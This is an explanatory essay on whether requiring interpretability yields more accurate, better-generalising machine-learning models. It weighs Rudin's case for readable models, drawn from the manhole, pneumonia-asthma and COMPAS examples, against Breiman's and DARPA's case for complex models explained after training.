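# Do interpretability requirements lead to better models that generalise better?

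## What is being required, and what counts as a better model

An interpretability requirement is a demand that people be able to understand how a machine-learning model reaches its outputs. It can come from a law, an organisation's procedures or developers' own design goals. Institutions use these models, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data, in decisions about bail, credit and medical care. Researchers disagree about whether requiring interpretability also produces models that are more accurate and perform better on new data.

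Whether interpretability requirements improve models affects how people should argue for them. If they do, a developer who cares only about accuracy has reason to accept them. If they reduce accuracy, someone has to justify the loss on other grounds. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, points out that people usually want interpretability as a means to trust, safety, fair procedure or public accountability, rather than for its own sake. They disagree about how much accuracy to give up for these goals. Among the writers Fazelpour discusses, Babic and colleagues would accept a less accurate model for allocating resources if procedural fairness required it, while London holds that in healthcare accuracy and reliability matter more than understanding.

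### Interpretable models, opaque models and explanations

An interpretable model is one whose developers have constrained its form so that people can follow its actual computation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a list of three rules for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years, which the CORELS algorithm derived from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. A reader can work out any prediction by hand and see what the list leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge.

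An opaque model, often called a black box, is too complicated for people to follow in that way. A common example is a boosted ensemble, in which the training algorithm builds a small decision tree, then adds more trees, perhaps hundreds, that each correct the errors of those before. The model's output is the sum of the trees' outputs. People can read any one of the trees, but they can't follow how all of them combine. Rudin also applies "black box" to models that a company keeps secret, such as COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Judging by its documentation, people could follow COMPAS if its owner published it. Publishing a model does much less to help when the model is complicated, since anyone can download the weights of a large open neural network and still understand little about how it works.

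A post hoc explanation describes an opaque model's behaviour using a separate method applied after training. For an image classifier, it is often a heat map laid over the image to show which regions most influenced the output. Rudin objects that such a map shows which pixels mattered but not how the network used them. In one of her examples, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially the same.

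Some authors use these words differently. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) reserves "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to knowledge of the subject. Others treat the two as synonyms.

Whether a model counts as interpretable depends on the reader and the domain, so there is no fixed test. For a table of patient records, a model that uses few variables is usually easier to understand. But an image classifier that used only a few pixels would hardly count as interpretable, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues remark in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). Even a linear model can be too hard to understand once it has many features and interactions, according to Molnar, König and colleagues in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic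 Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues observe that a developer may want details of a network's internal mechanism, a clinician the medical features behind a diagnosis, and a policymaker a summary of how the whole system behaves.

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) leave interpretability undefined. They assume that somebody has judged which models are interpretable, and study what happens when developers must choose from those models.

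### Three demands under one name

People who call for interpretability may be asking developers to use only interpretable models, to explain whatever model they use, or to make human understanding a constraint on training. These requirements affect a model differently, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others.

If developers are required to use only interpretable models, a team with an accurate boosted ensemble must replace it with a rule list or something equally readable. The team will lose accuracy if no readable model does as well, and whether one does depends on the problem.

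A demand for explanations usually leaves the choice of model open. Many post hoc methods work on any model, so, as Fazelpour notes, using them involves no trade-off with accuracy. They also don't directly improve the model, because its predictions stay the same. Any gain has to come from people who study the explanation, notice a fault and then change the model or the data. But a demand for explanations can also restrict the choice of model. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a case in which a classifier counts as interpretable only if human annotators find its highlighted image regions sensible. A requirement like that would rule out models whose explanations the annotators reject.

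Making training answer to human understanding changes what the model learns while leaving its general form alone. In explanation supervision, people mark the input features that ought not to matter, and training penalises the model for relying on them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) does this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L = E + \lambda P + \mu R, \qquad E = -\sum_{n} \log p_n, \qquad P = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, s_{nd}^2$$

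The term $E$, for right answers, is the ordinary classification loss, which grows when the model gives a low probability $p_n$ to the correct class of example $n$. In the term $P$, for right reasons, $A_{nd}$ is 1 where a person has marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The quantity $s_{nd}$ is the derivative of the model's summed log-probabilities with respect to that feature, so it measures how much this sum changes when the feature changes slightly. $P$ therefore penalises sensitivity to marked features, with a weight $\lambda$ that the developer sets. The last term, $R$, has its own weight $\mu$ and discourages large parameters.

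A network produced by this procedure is as opaque as any other, because the procedure constrains its reasons without making its computation readable. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe a related approach in which developers build experts' symbolic rules into a neural network before or during training. They suggest that being confident that the network follows those rules can substitute for an explicit explanation.

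### Overfitting, spurious correlation and the limits of a test set

A better model, for most of this debate, is one that generalises better, meaning that it performs well on data outside its training set. Dziugaite and colleagues give the standard formal version. If new cases $(x, y)$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the risk of a classifier $h$ is its probability of error on such a case, and its empirical risk is the share of the $m$ training examples that it gets wrong:

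$$\text{risk}(h) = \Pr\big(h(x)\neq y\big), \qquad \text{empirical risk}(h) = \frac{\text{number of training errors}}{m}$$

Developers want low risk but can only measure error on the examples they have. An overfitted model has fitted accidents of the training sample that do not recur in new data, so its error on that sample is lower than its risk. The usual safeguard is to set aside a random portion of the data before training and test the model on that.

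This safeguard depends on new cases coming from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Such a shift can reveal that the model relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. A random test set conceals this reliance, which researchers also call shortcut learning.

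Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia classifier on equal numbers of chest scans from its respiratory ward and its outpatient clinic. Pneumonia is present in 90% of the ward scans and 10% of the clinic scans, and only the ward's machine prints a label in the corner of each image. A classifier that memorised the individual training scans would score 100% on them but about 50% on held-out scans, which is no better than guessing, so testing would reveal the overfitting. A classifier that predicts pneumonia whenever the printed label is present would score 90% on both sets, because the held-out scans carry the same labels in the same proportions, so testing would not reveal the problem. At a second hospital, whose machines print no such label, this classifier would miss every case of pneumonia.

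*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the same failure in a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. The stars and moons in the training images differed in shape, position and number of white pixels, so no test on similar images could have shown which of these the network was using.

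Cases close to the invented one have occurred in real hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems, where ranking images only by which system they came from scored 0.861. On images from a third system, in Indiana, the network scored 0.815.

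A separate network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the images from those two systems, helped by metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the frame. That alone does not prove that the pneumonia network used this information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns against this inference because a cue can be present in a model's internal representation without affecting its predictions. But Zech and colleagues also varied how useful the cue was. When they sampled the training data so that both systems had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 positive cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap in the unbalanced condition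 is far too wide to be explained by that imprecision. Zech and colleagues explicitly distinguish this failure from overfitting, since every score came from held-out images.

Testing at another hospital does not fully solve the problem either. X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube inserted to treat it. Zech and colleagues point out that a classifier could detect the tube, which is commonly used everywhere, and then fail on the untreated patients in an emergency department who most need the diagnosis. The problem persists with newer methods. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts and hospital-specific workflows among the causes of fragile models.

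An interpretability requirement might therefore reduce overfitting without reducing reliance on spurious correlations, or the reverse. A one-rule model that predicts pneumonia from the ward label is easy to read and barely overfits, yet it fails at the next hospital. Because the model is readable, someone who knows what the label is might notice the rule and reject it.

### Two recurring tools

Much of the evidence on these questions concerns generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve per input feature. *BAM* (2026), a paper that proposes a new variant, writes the general form as

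$$g(y) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x_i)$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant, $f_i$ is the curve for feature $i$, and $g$ puts the outcome on a scale suited to addition, usually the log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. Say that a model of disease risk has a constant of −2, and that a patient's body-mass index adds 0.6 and their age 0.9. The total is −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 38%. Because each curve depends on one feature only, a reader can plot it and see that feature's whole effect. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) notes that such plots can reveal flaws in a model, but also that they range from smooth lines to jagged steps, some of which are harder to read. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is straight. Newer versions fit more flexible curves, with boosted trees in the explainable boosting machine and with a small neural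 network per feature in neural additive models. What a plain GAM cannot represent is an effect of one feature that depends on the value of another, unless developers add a term for that pair.

Feature attribution, the most common form of post hoc explanation, scores how much each part of the input mattered to an output. The heat map is one example. Many methods require the scores to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the model's output for the actual input $x$ and for a reference input $x'$, such as a blank image or an average patient. In a GAM, each feature's score is the change in its own curve. Where features interact, there is no single correct way to divide the difference. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, 2 and 3, to give 6. Setting either input to 0 makes the output 0, so a method that scores by removal gives each input 6, for a total of 12. The Shapley value, a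 rule from game theory that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could enter, gives each input 3. If the reference value is 1 instead of 0, the Shapley scores become 2 and 3. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also caution that most attributions do not measure causal effects.

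### The competing views

Rudin and others hold that interpretability often raises accuracy, because people who can read a model find errors in it and in its data. Their opponents hold that simpler models predict less well, and that post hoc methods can explain a complex model without any loss of accuracy. *Improving Explanations* (2026) summarises both sides. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that requiring interpretability can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the gain from reduced overfitting outweighs the loss from excluding good models.

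## The view that interpretable models come out better

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that, on the problems she works on, interpretability usually makes a project's final model more accurate. Most comparisons of algorithms run each one once on a fixed dataset and rank the scores. In practice, Rudin says, a team looks at its first results, finds something wrong with the data, fixes it and trains again. She thinks an interpretable model makes this process work better, so that "more interpretability leads to better overall accuracy".

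### The argument

Rudin's first premise is that deep neural networks and boosted trees are often no more accurate than logistic regression or a short list of rules when the data is structured and properly prepared. Structured data here means tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. Tuning an algorithm can change its score more than switching to a different one. Rudin also suspects that published comparisons exaggerate the differences, because reviewers often reject papers that report small gains and researchers put more effort into tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with.

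Credit data from the scoring company FICO fit this premise. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, used seven methods to predict loan defaults from 23 features of people's credit histories. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the least accurate, at 69.7%. An interpretable model that adds up scores in two stages was the most accurate, at 73.8%. Logistic regression scored 73.1%, and boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network scored about 72%. Each result varied by two or three percentage points between test samples, so the order of the top methods means little. FICO released the data for a 2018 contest and asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered the two-stage model instead and won one of the prizes.

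Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes results like these to noise. A problem is noisy if the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, as when two applicants have identical credit histories and only one defaults. Noise makes it hard to tell good models apart, so many models perform about equally well, and some of those are likely to be simple. Recognising a chair in a photograph is not noisy, and Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language. She added in an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for a large language model. Her argument therefore applies mainly to areas such as lending, bail, equipment maintenance and much of medicine.

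Equal accuracy removes a reason to prefer the opaque model, but to show that the readable model is better, Rudin also needs the premises that the data contain faults and that people find those faults by reading the model. In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin lists a trustworthy dataset among the assumptions that users of black boxes make, and says flatly that the dataset is not trustworthy. Testing on held-out records does not reveal the faults if those records contain them too. A person who can follow the model's computation may see that it relies on something absurd. Rudin argues that a team using an opaque model with a separate explanation has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

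The last premise is that repairing the data improves accuracy more than changing the algorithm. If algorithms differ by one percentage point and repairing the data adds several, a team should choose the algorithm that helps it find repairs. Rudin uses this point against a well-known sketch from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as interpretability rises. The sketch was not based on actual data, and it appears to assume a fixed dataset.

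Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can be difficult to build. Finding the best short rule list or scoring system is computationally hard, and deciding what counts as readable takes knowledge of the field. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues add that people are rarely satisfied with the first readable model they see, because they notice flaws in it, and that standard algorithms offer no simple way to correct those flaws. The team has to restate each objection as a new optimisation problem and train again.

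### Predicting manhole fires in New York

Rudin came to this view through a project with Con Edison, New York City's power company. In 2004, Con Edison and Columbia University together began testing whether old maintenance records could predict equipment failures. One task was to rank manholes by their risk of a fire, an explosion or serious smoke in the coming year. These events usually happen after the insulation on low-voltage cables breaks down, which can take months or years.

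The records, which included notes that dispatchers had typed during past incidents, inspection reports, and cable data from the accounting department, were in poor condition. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues report in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (2012) that the term "service box" appeared in at least 38 different forms. At first, the team could match only about half of the cable records to the manholes the cables entered. The team corrected spellings and location codes, and where several manholes were possible it chose the nearest, since these cables are short. That raised the share to about three-quarters. A chart of cable lengths then showed that about 5% of the matched cables were too long to be real, and the team used those cases to find further errors.

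Rudin told AIhub that she began with a black-box method, which was "a disaster" because it led her to suggest repairs that made no sense. More complex methods, including boosting, did no better than logistic regression. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But the power engineers could understand a logistic regression model, and their comments helped the team to correct the dataset and refine the problem. According to Rudin, the most accurate models were sparse, using only a few features that the team had developed over these rounds of revision.

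In the 2012 paper, the model gave each manhole a score, a weighted sum of features that an engineer would recognise. A program that Con Edison staff called the "report card" then showed engineers why a manhole had its rank, along with its raw and processed records. Before this program, studying a single manhole took days and still left gaps. Such case studies matter because errors tend to collect at the top of a ranking. If the team wrongly links several extra failures to one piece of equipment, it looks especially dangerous, and anyone who checks its history can find the mistake.

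Some of the faults would have made a model look better than it was. Con Edison often replaced cables and added neutral ones, which carry no current, after a serious event. The cable data were a recent snapshot, so a manhole with many neutral cables had probably already had such an event. A model that used this feature would seem to predict past events well but fail on future ones. Rudin and colleagues concluded they could not use the neutral-cable data for prediction.

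For a blind test, the team ranked 27,212 manholes in the Bronx using data that ended before 2009, then checked which ones had serious events that year. Eighteen did, and 8 of them were in the top tenth of the ranking, where a random ranking would have put about 2. Before the project, many Con Edison engineers had not thought such prediction realistic. But 18 is a small number, and the test shows only that the final system worked, not how much worse it would have been if the engineers had never seen a readable model.

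### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, involving several US institutions, that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy) of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project's researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression because they considered the networks too risky to use on patients.

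The reason was a rule that a different, readable system had learned, which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But the hospitals wanted to use the prediction to decide which patients to admit. A model that rated asthmatics as low risk could have led them to send these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

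The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew how to deal with it, for example by removing the asthma column or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong with them. If doctors also treated pregnant patients aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have known. The logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

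Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of these datasets with a GAM, which adds up one curve per feature. The dataset had 46 features and covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. They also trained a version with added terms for 10 pairs of features, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. They then repeated the comparison on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 features and almost 200,000 patients in the training set. The AUCs were as follows.

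| Model | Pneumonia death | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The two GAMs did best on pneumonia, though the scores of all five methods were within 0.015 of one another. On hospital readmission, the GAM with pairs tied with boosted trees. The comparison leaves out the 1990s neural networks, but a later talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the new model matched the best of them on the pneumonia data.

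The GAM showed the effect of asthma in its own graph, where patients with asthma had lower risk. Caruana and colleagues say an expert can correct this by deleting the term, which sets its contribution to zero, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a term does not shift the model's predictions up or down overall, because each term averages zero across the training patients. Suppose a patient has a log-odds score of −2.5, including −0.3 for asthma, and so a predicted risk of death of 7.6%. Deleting the term raises the predicted risk to 10.0%, and redrawing it as +0.3 raises it to 13.0%. We cannot tell from the records which figure is right, because they contain little evidence about asthmatic patients whom doctors did not treat intensively.

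In other graphs, a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended investigating before editing either term. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, which led them to discover that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and recorded it as zero, the value entered for 91% of patients. As Rudin's argument would lead us to expect, they found this fault in the records because they could see how the model had used them.

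The case is weaker as evidence about accuracy. Caruana and colleagues give no test result for the edited model, and the ordinary test could not have shown an improvement. The held-out patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care, so asthma was associated with lower risk among them too. Removing the term would probably have lowered the measured AUC slightly. The edit would help only after hospitals began to use the model to decide whom to admit, because the model would then cause a distribution shift by changing the care patients receive. Caruana (2017) later made the point with an imaginary model that was trained on a million patients and had a test AUC of 0.95. He said it would not be safe to use, because an expert must first be able to understand and edit it.

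The larger task also shows that a GAM can be hard to read in practice. The hospital-return model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to inspect one by one, so Caruana and colleagues looked at three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk. An expert can check individual predictions this way, but could miss a mistaken term that never ranks highly for the patients being checked.

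### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's criminal justice example compares the three-rule list described earlier with COMPAS. The list uses only age, number of past offences and, in one rule, sex, whereas COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs and may include socio-economic information. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false positives and true and false negatives, which is what Rudin means when she calls them equally accurate.

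The CORELS algorithm, which produced the list, searches for the rule list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training cases misclassified}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and $\lambda$ is the price of an extra rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. For the Broward County data, CORELS found the best possible list by this measure in under a minute. If a short list performs badly, the analyst therefore knows that the limit on its form is to blame and not a poor search.

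Using fewer inputs also leaves fewer chances for mistakes. Staff enter the COMPAS answers by hand, and Rudin calculates that with 137 answers and a 1% error rate, about 75% of surveys would contain at least one typing error. She cites the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score. A test on clean data would not show this loss of accuracy. But the benefit comes from using few inputs, so an opaque model with three inputs would have it too.

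The comparison gives only limited support to the claim that interpretability raises accuracy. The two models performed about equally well, and Rudin does not describe anyone reading the rule list, finding a fault and improving it. COMPAS is also an unusual example of an opaque model, because it is secret rather than complicated and experts designed it without using a standard learning algorithm. CORELS had the further advantage of being trained on records from the county used for the comparison. Still, the result shows that COMPAS's secret design and more than 100 additional inputs did not make it visibly more accurate there, and Rudin cites other studies that found little difference between simple and complex models of reoffending.

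### How much of the gain comes from readability

Only the manhole project includes every step of Rudin's argument, and Rudin took part in it. She says that reprocessing the data brought significant improvements but gives no figure. The 2012 paper gives figures over time for a related task, predicting failures in the large cables that feed the network. The 15% of cables the system ranked most at risk accounted for under 30% of failures in 2005 and over 60% by 2008. But the team had also changed how it built training examples and begun to train separate models for different parts of the city, so these figures cannot show what readability contributed.

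To measure that, someone would have to give one group of engineers a readable model and a similar group an opaque model with explanations, allow both the same time to repair the data, and compare the models' final accuracy. The manhole and pneumonia projects had no such comparison group. Rudin still uses the manhole project as the main example of the whole process in accounts from 2025 and 2026.

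Much of the improvement might have come from the engineers' knowledge and from close attention to the records. The team found the impossibly long cables by charting cable lengths, which required no predictive model. The report card displayed the raw records as well as the model's reasons, so an engineer could have spotted some errors from the records alone. In other cases, confusion over time zones and over when staff had entered records made some consequences of failures appear to come before them. Models that used these clues made perfect predictions, which on a problem like this are a warning sign even if no one can read the model.

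People can also find faults in opaque models. Rudin cites Zech and colleagues, who discovered that the pneumonia network described in the previous section was responding to the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine. She says that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem, which concedes that an explanation of an opaque model can sometimes be enough. Her premise is safer as the weaker claim that faults are easier to find in a readable model, rather than that people can find them only there.

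Another objection is that a team might need a readable model only to find and repair faults in the data, and could then put an opaque one into service. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues write that with well-constructed features "any reasonable algorithm will perform well", and that data preparation mattered more than the choice of algorithm. If so, a black box trained on the repaired manhole data should have done about as well as the simple model. When Rudin told AIhub that accuracy became much better than the black boxes could achieve, she may have been comparing a simple model trained on repaired data with black boxes trained on the earlier version.

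The 1990s pneumonia researchers had a good reason not to do that, because a more accurate opaque model has learned something that the readable one has not, which could be another asthma rule. Equally accurate models can also rely on different patterns. On the FICO data, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss grew. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate increased the loss of the boosted trees by 18% but that of logistic regression by only 2%. Scrambling the share of available credit in use increased their losses by 3% and 23% respectively. An expert who had checked the logistic regression would have learned little about what the boosted trees were doing. If the opaque model is no more accurate, there is little reason to take that risk. The objection is strongest where the opaque model is clearly more accurate, but Rudin says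 she has not met a high-stakes application that needs an opaque model.

Reading a model can also make it worse, if people remove a pattern that is surprising but real. The manhole engineers expected a forecast of about 60 days to be useful, but events were almost impossible to predict over so short a period, and the team changed to a full year. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumped at ages 67 and 86. A doctor might reasonably smooth out both jumps as accidents of the sample. Caruana and colleagues thought the first could be real, perhaps because retirement changed people's insurance and how soon they sought care, but they were less sure about the second. They also fitted a GAM with smoother curves, closer to what most people would expect. Its accuracy fell to nearly that of logistic regression, and they concluded that the lost detail was probably real.

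As a safeguard, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues propose computing all the simple models that are nearly as accurate as the best one and letting experts choose among them. An expert who dislikes a pattern can then reject it only if some other model predicts almost as well without it. This would protect a real pattern that matters for accuracy. But it might also have protected the asthma rule, which reflected a real pattern in the hospital's records and helped to predict who had died. To reject that rule, the researchers had to know how doctors had treated the asthma patients, and the model did not contain that information.

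## The view that accuracy needs complex models, explained after training

Rudin's argument covers problems where a readable model predicts about as well as any other. Her opponents think that readable models do noticeably worse on many important problems, and that developers should then train the most accurate model they can and explain it afterwards. The statistician Leo Breiman, who had worked as a consultant for thirteen years, made an influential early case for this view. He helped develop decision trees, which are very readable, as well as random forests, which are very hard to read.

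### Breiman's Occam dilemma

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal trials. One branch was for a slow district, and he later heard one judge tell another that he had known those colleagues "were dragging their feet". But Breiman gave trees only a B for prediction. Random forests, which take a vote among perhaps 100 trees grown with some randomness, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

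He compared the two methods on ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on held-out data every time. Five of the results are below.

| Dataset | Number of inputs | Error of a single tree | Error of a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass | 9 | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Letters | 16 | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 17.1% | 6.2% |

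Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler explanations are better. He wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and advised statisticians to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". But the size of the conflict varied widely between datasets. On the diabetes data, the random forest was wrong about a quarter of the time, and the decision tree did almost as well. On letters and digits, which people can usually recognise at a glance, the forest made about a third as many errors as the tree. This fits Rudin's view that complexity helps least where outcomes are noisy.

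Breiman also thought that a simple model could mislead people about the subject they were studying, and concluded that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information". His example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Guessing that everyone survived gave an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression on all 19 variables reduced the error to 17.4%, and a random forest reduced it to 12.3%. Variables 7 and 11 had the largest weights in the logistic regression relative to their uncertainty, but a logistic regression that used only those two had an error of 22.9%, which is worse than guessing. Breiman then scrambled the forest's variables one at a time and measured how much its error grew. Variables 12 and 17 mattered most, and a forest that used either one alone had an error of 14.3%. A doctor who relied on the logistic regression to decide which variables to study would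 therefore have chosen the wrong ones.

The example is less decisive than it looks. The forest misclassified about eight fewer patients than the full logistic regression. When Breiman gave logistic regression only variable 12, its error fell to 15.7%, which is more than half of the forest's improvement over guessing. The forest may have been most useful for showing which variable a simple model should use.

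Another statistician, David Cox, objected in a published comment that people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike those in their data. His example was predicting how US cancer rates would change if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. Held-out records cannot test such a prediction, and Cox thought it would be very uncertain without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed about cases like this. He said that developers of models already in use should collect new data when conditions changed and train again. That works if they notice the change and can wait for the new data. In the pneumonia project, those data would have included the deaths of asthmatic patients whom hospitals had sent home.

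### Features that nobody wrote down

The case for complex models is strongest for images, sound and language. A table of patient records already has meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure, because someone chose them, but a photograph is only a grid of brightness values to a computer. A single pixel is little help in telling whether the picture contains a dog, and moving the dog slightly changes many of the values at once. Before a short rule list could recognise dogs, someone would have to define an ear or a patch of fur as a formula over pixels. People recognise dogs easily but can't write down how. Speech and text present the same difficulty, since the meaning of a sound or a word depends on what surrounds it.

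Researchers spent decades trying to write features by hand or derive simple ones automatically. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that neither approach worked well enough on images or language. Deep neural networks did better because they develop their own features during training. On this account, large language models improved as they grew because they could pick up subtle dependencies between words that are hard to state but necessary for predicting the next word. Rudin suspects that a well-designed readable model could also use any useful patterns that opaque models find. Crook and colleagues reply that, for images and language, decades of failed attempts make such a readable model unlikely.

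Breiman's digits, 256-pixel images from handwritten postal codes, show the pattern on a small scale. A single decision tree misclassified 17.1% of them, a random forest 6.2%, and a neural network that engineers had designed for the task 5.1%. A support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible gap, misclassified 4.1%. It used every product of up to four pixels, about 186 million in all.

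Today's strongest AI systems are all large neural networks, so a rule that allowed only interpretable models would exclude them. But their success doesn't show that a bank needs a large neural network to assess a table of credit histories. Crook and colleagues defend the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only for "some real-world tasks".

### Explaining the model afterwards

On this view, developers can also keep the accurate model and meet a demand for interpretability with post hoc explanations. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, define a trade-off as a hard choice between two goals that people cannot achieve at the same time. By this definition, there would be no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability if post hoc explanations gave people everything they wanted from interpretability.

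Breiman describes a computer scientist who used large neural networks to pick stocks for a money management company. When asked how he explained the networks to clients, the man said that his group fitted decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" he added. Breiman took this as evidence that interpretability is a secondary goal that a company can work around. Nothing in the story suggests that the trees improved the networks, or that anyone checked how closely the trees matched them.

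The best-known attempt to explain complex models properly began with DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals. It asserted an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability and asked for work on three approaches. The first was to alter deep networks so that their features were easier to explain, and the second was to develop better interpretable models. The third, "model induction", was to treat any model as a black box and infer an approximate, readable model from its behaviour, which was a more sophisticated version of the stock-picker's trees.

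*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a programme that started in May 2017 and was due to last four years, with 11 teams building systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. The intended users were people such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to act on a system's recommendation. In the planned experiments, people would do a task with full, partial or no explanations, and also with an ordinary system that could not explain itself. Researchers would measure participants' satisfaction, their ability to predict the system's behaviour, their performance and whether they trusted the system when they should. They would also measure whether participants could find and correct the system's errors, but only as "extra credit". DARPA mainly wanted people to make better use of the models they were given, and improving the models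 was secondary.

The programme's much-copied chart plots learning performance against explainability, with neural networks at the accurate but unexplainable end and decision trees at the other. Gunning and Aha themselves call the chart "notional". Rudin complains that it plots no data and has no units on either axis, and asks whether it would be fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She also says that anyone can manufacture a trade-off by removing parts of a good model until it gets worse. She thinks belief in the trade-off has discouraged many researchers from trying to build an interpretable model. A single curve for all problems is also misleading because the gap in accuracy varies by problem. In Breiman's own results, his forest barely beat a tree on the diabetes data but beat it easily on the digits data.

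### The fidelity objection

Rudin's main objection to post hoc explanations is that they lack perfect fidelity, meaning they don't always match what the model computes. She argues that if a readable explanation matched the opaque model in every case, people could use the explanation instead, so any explanation they need alongside the model must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

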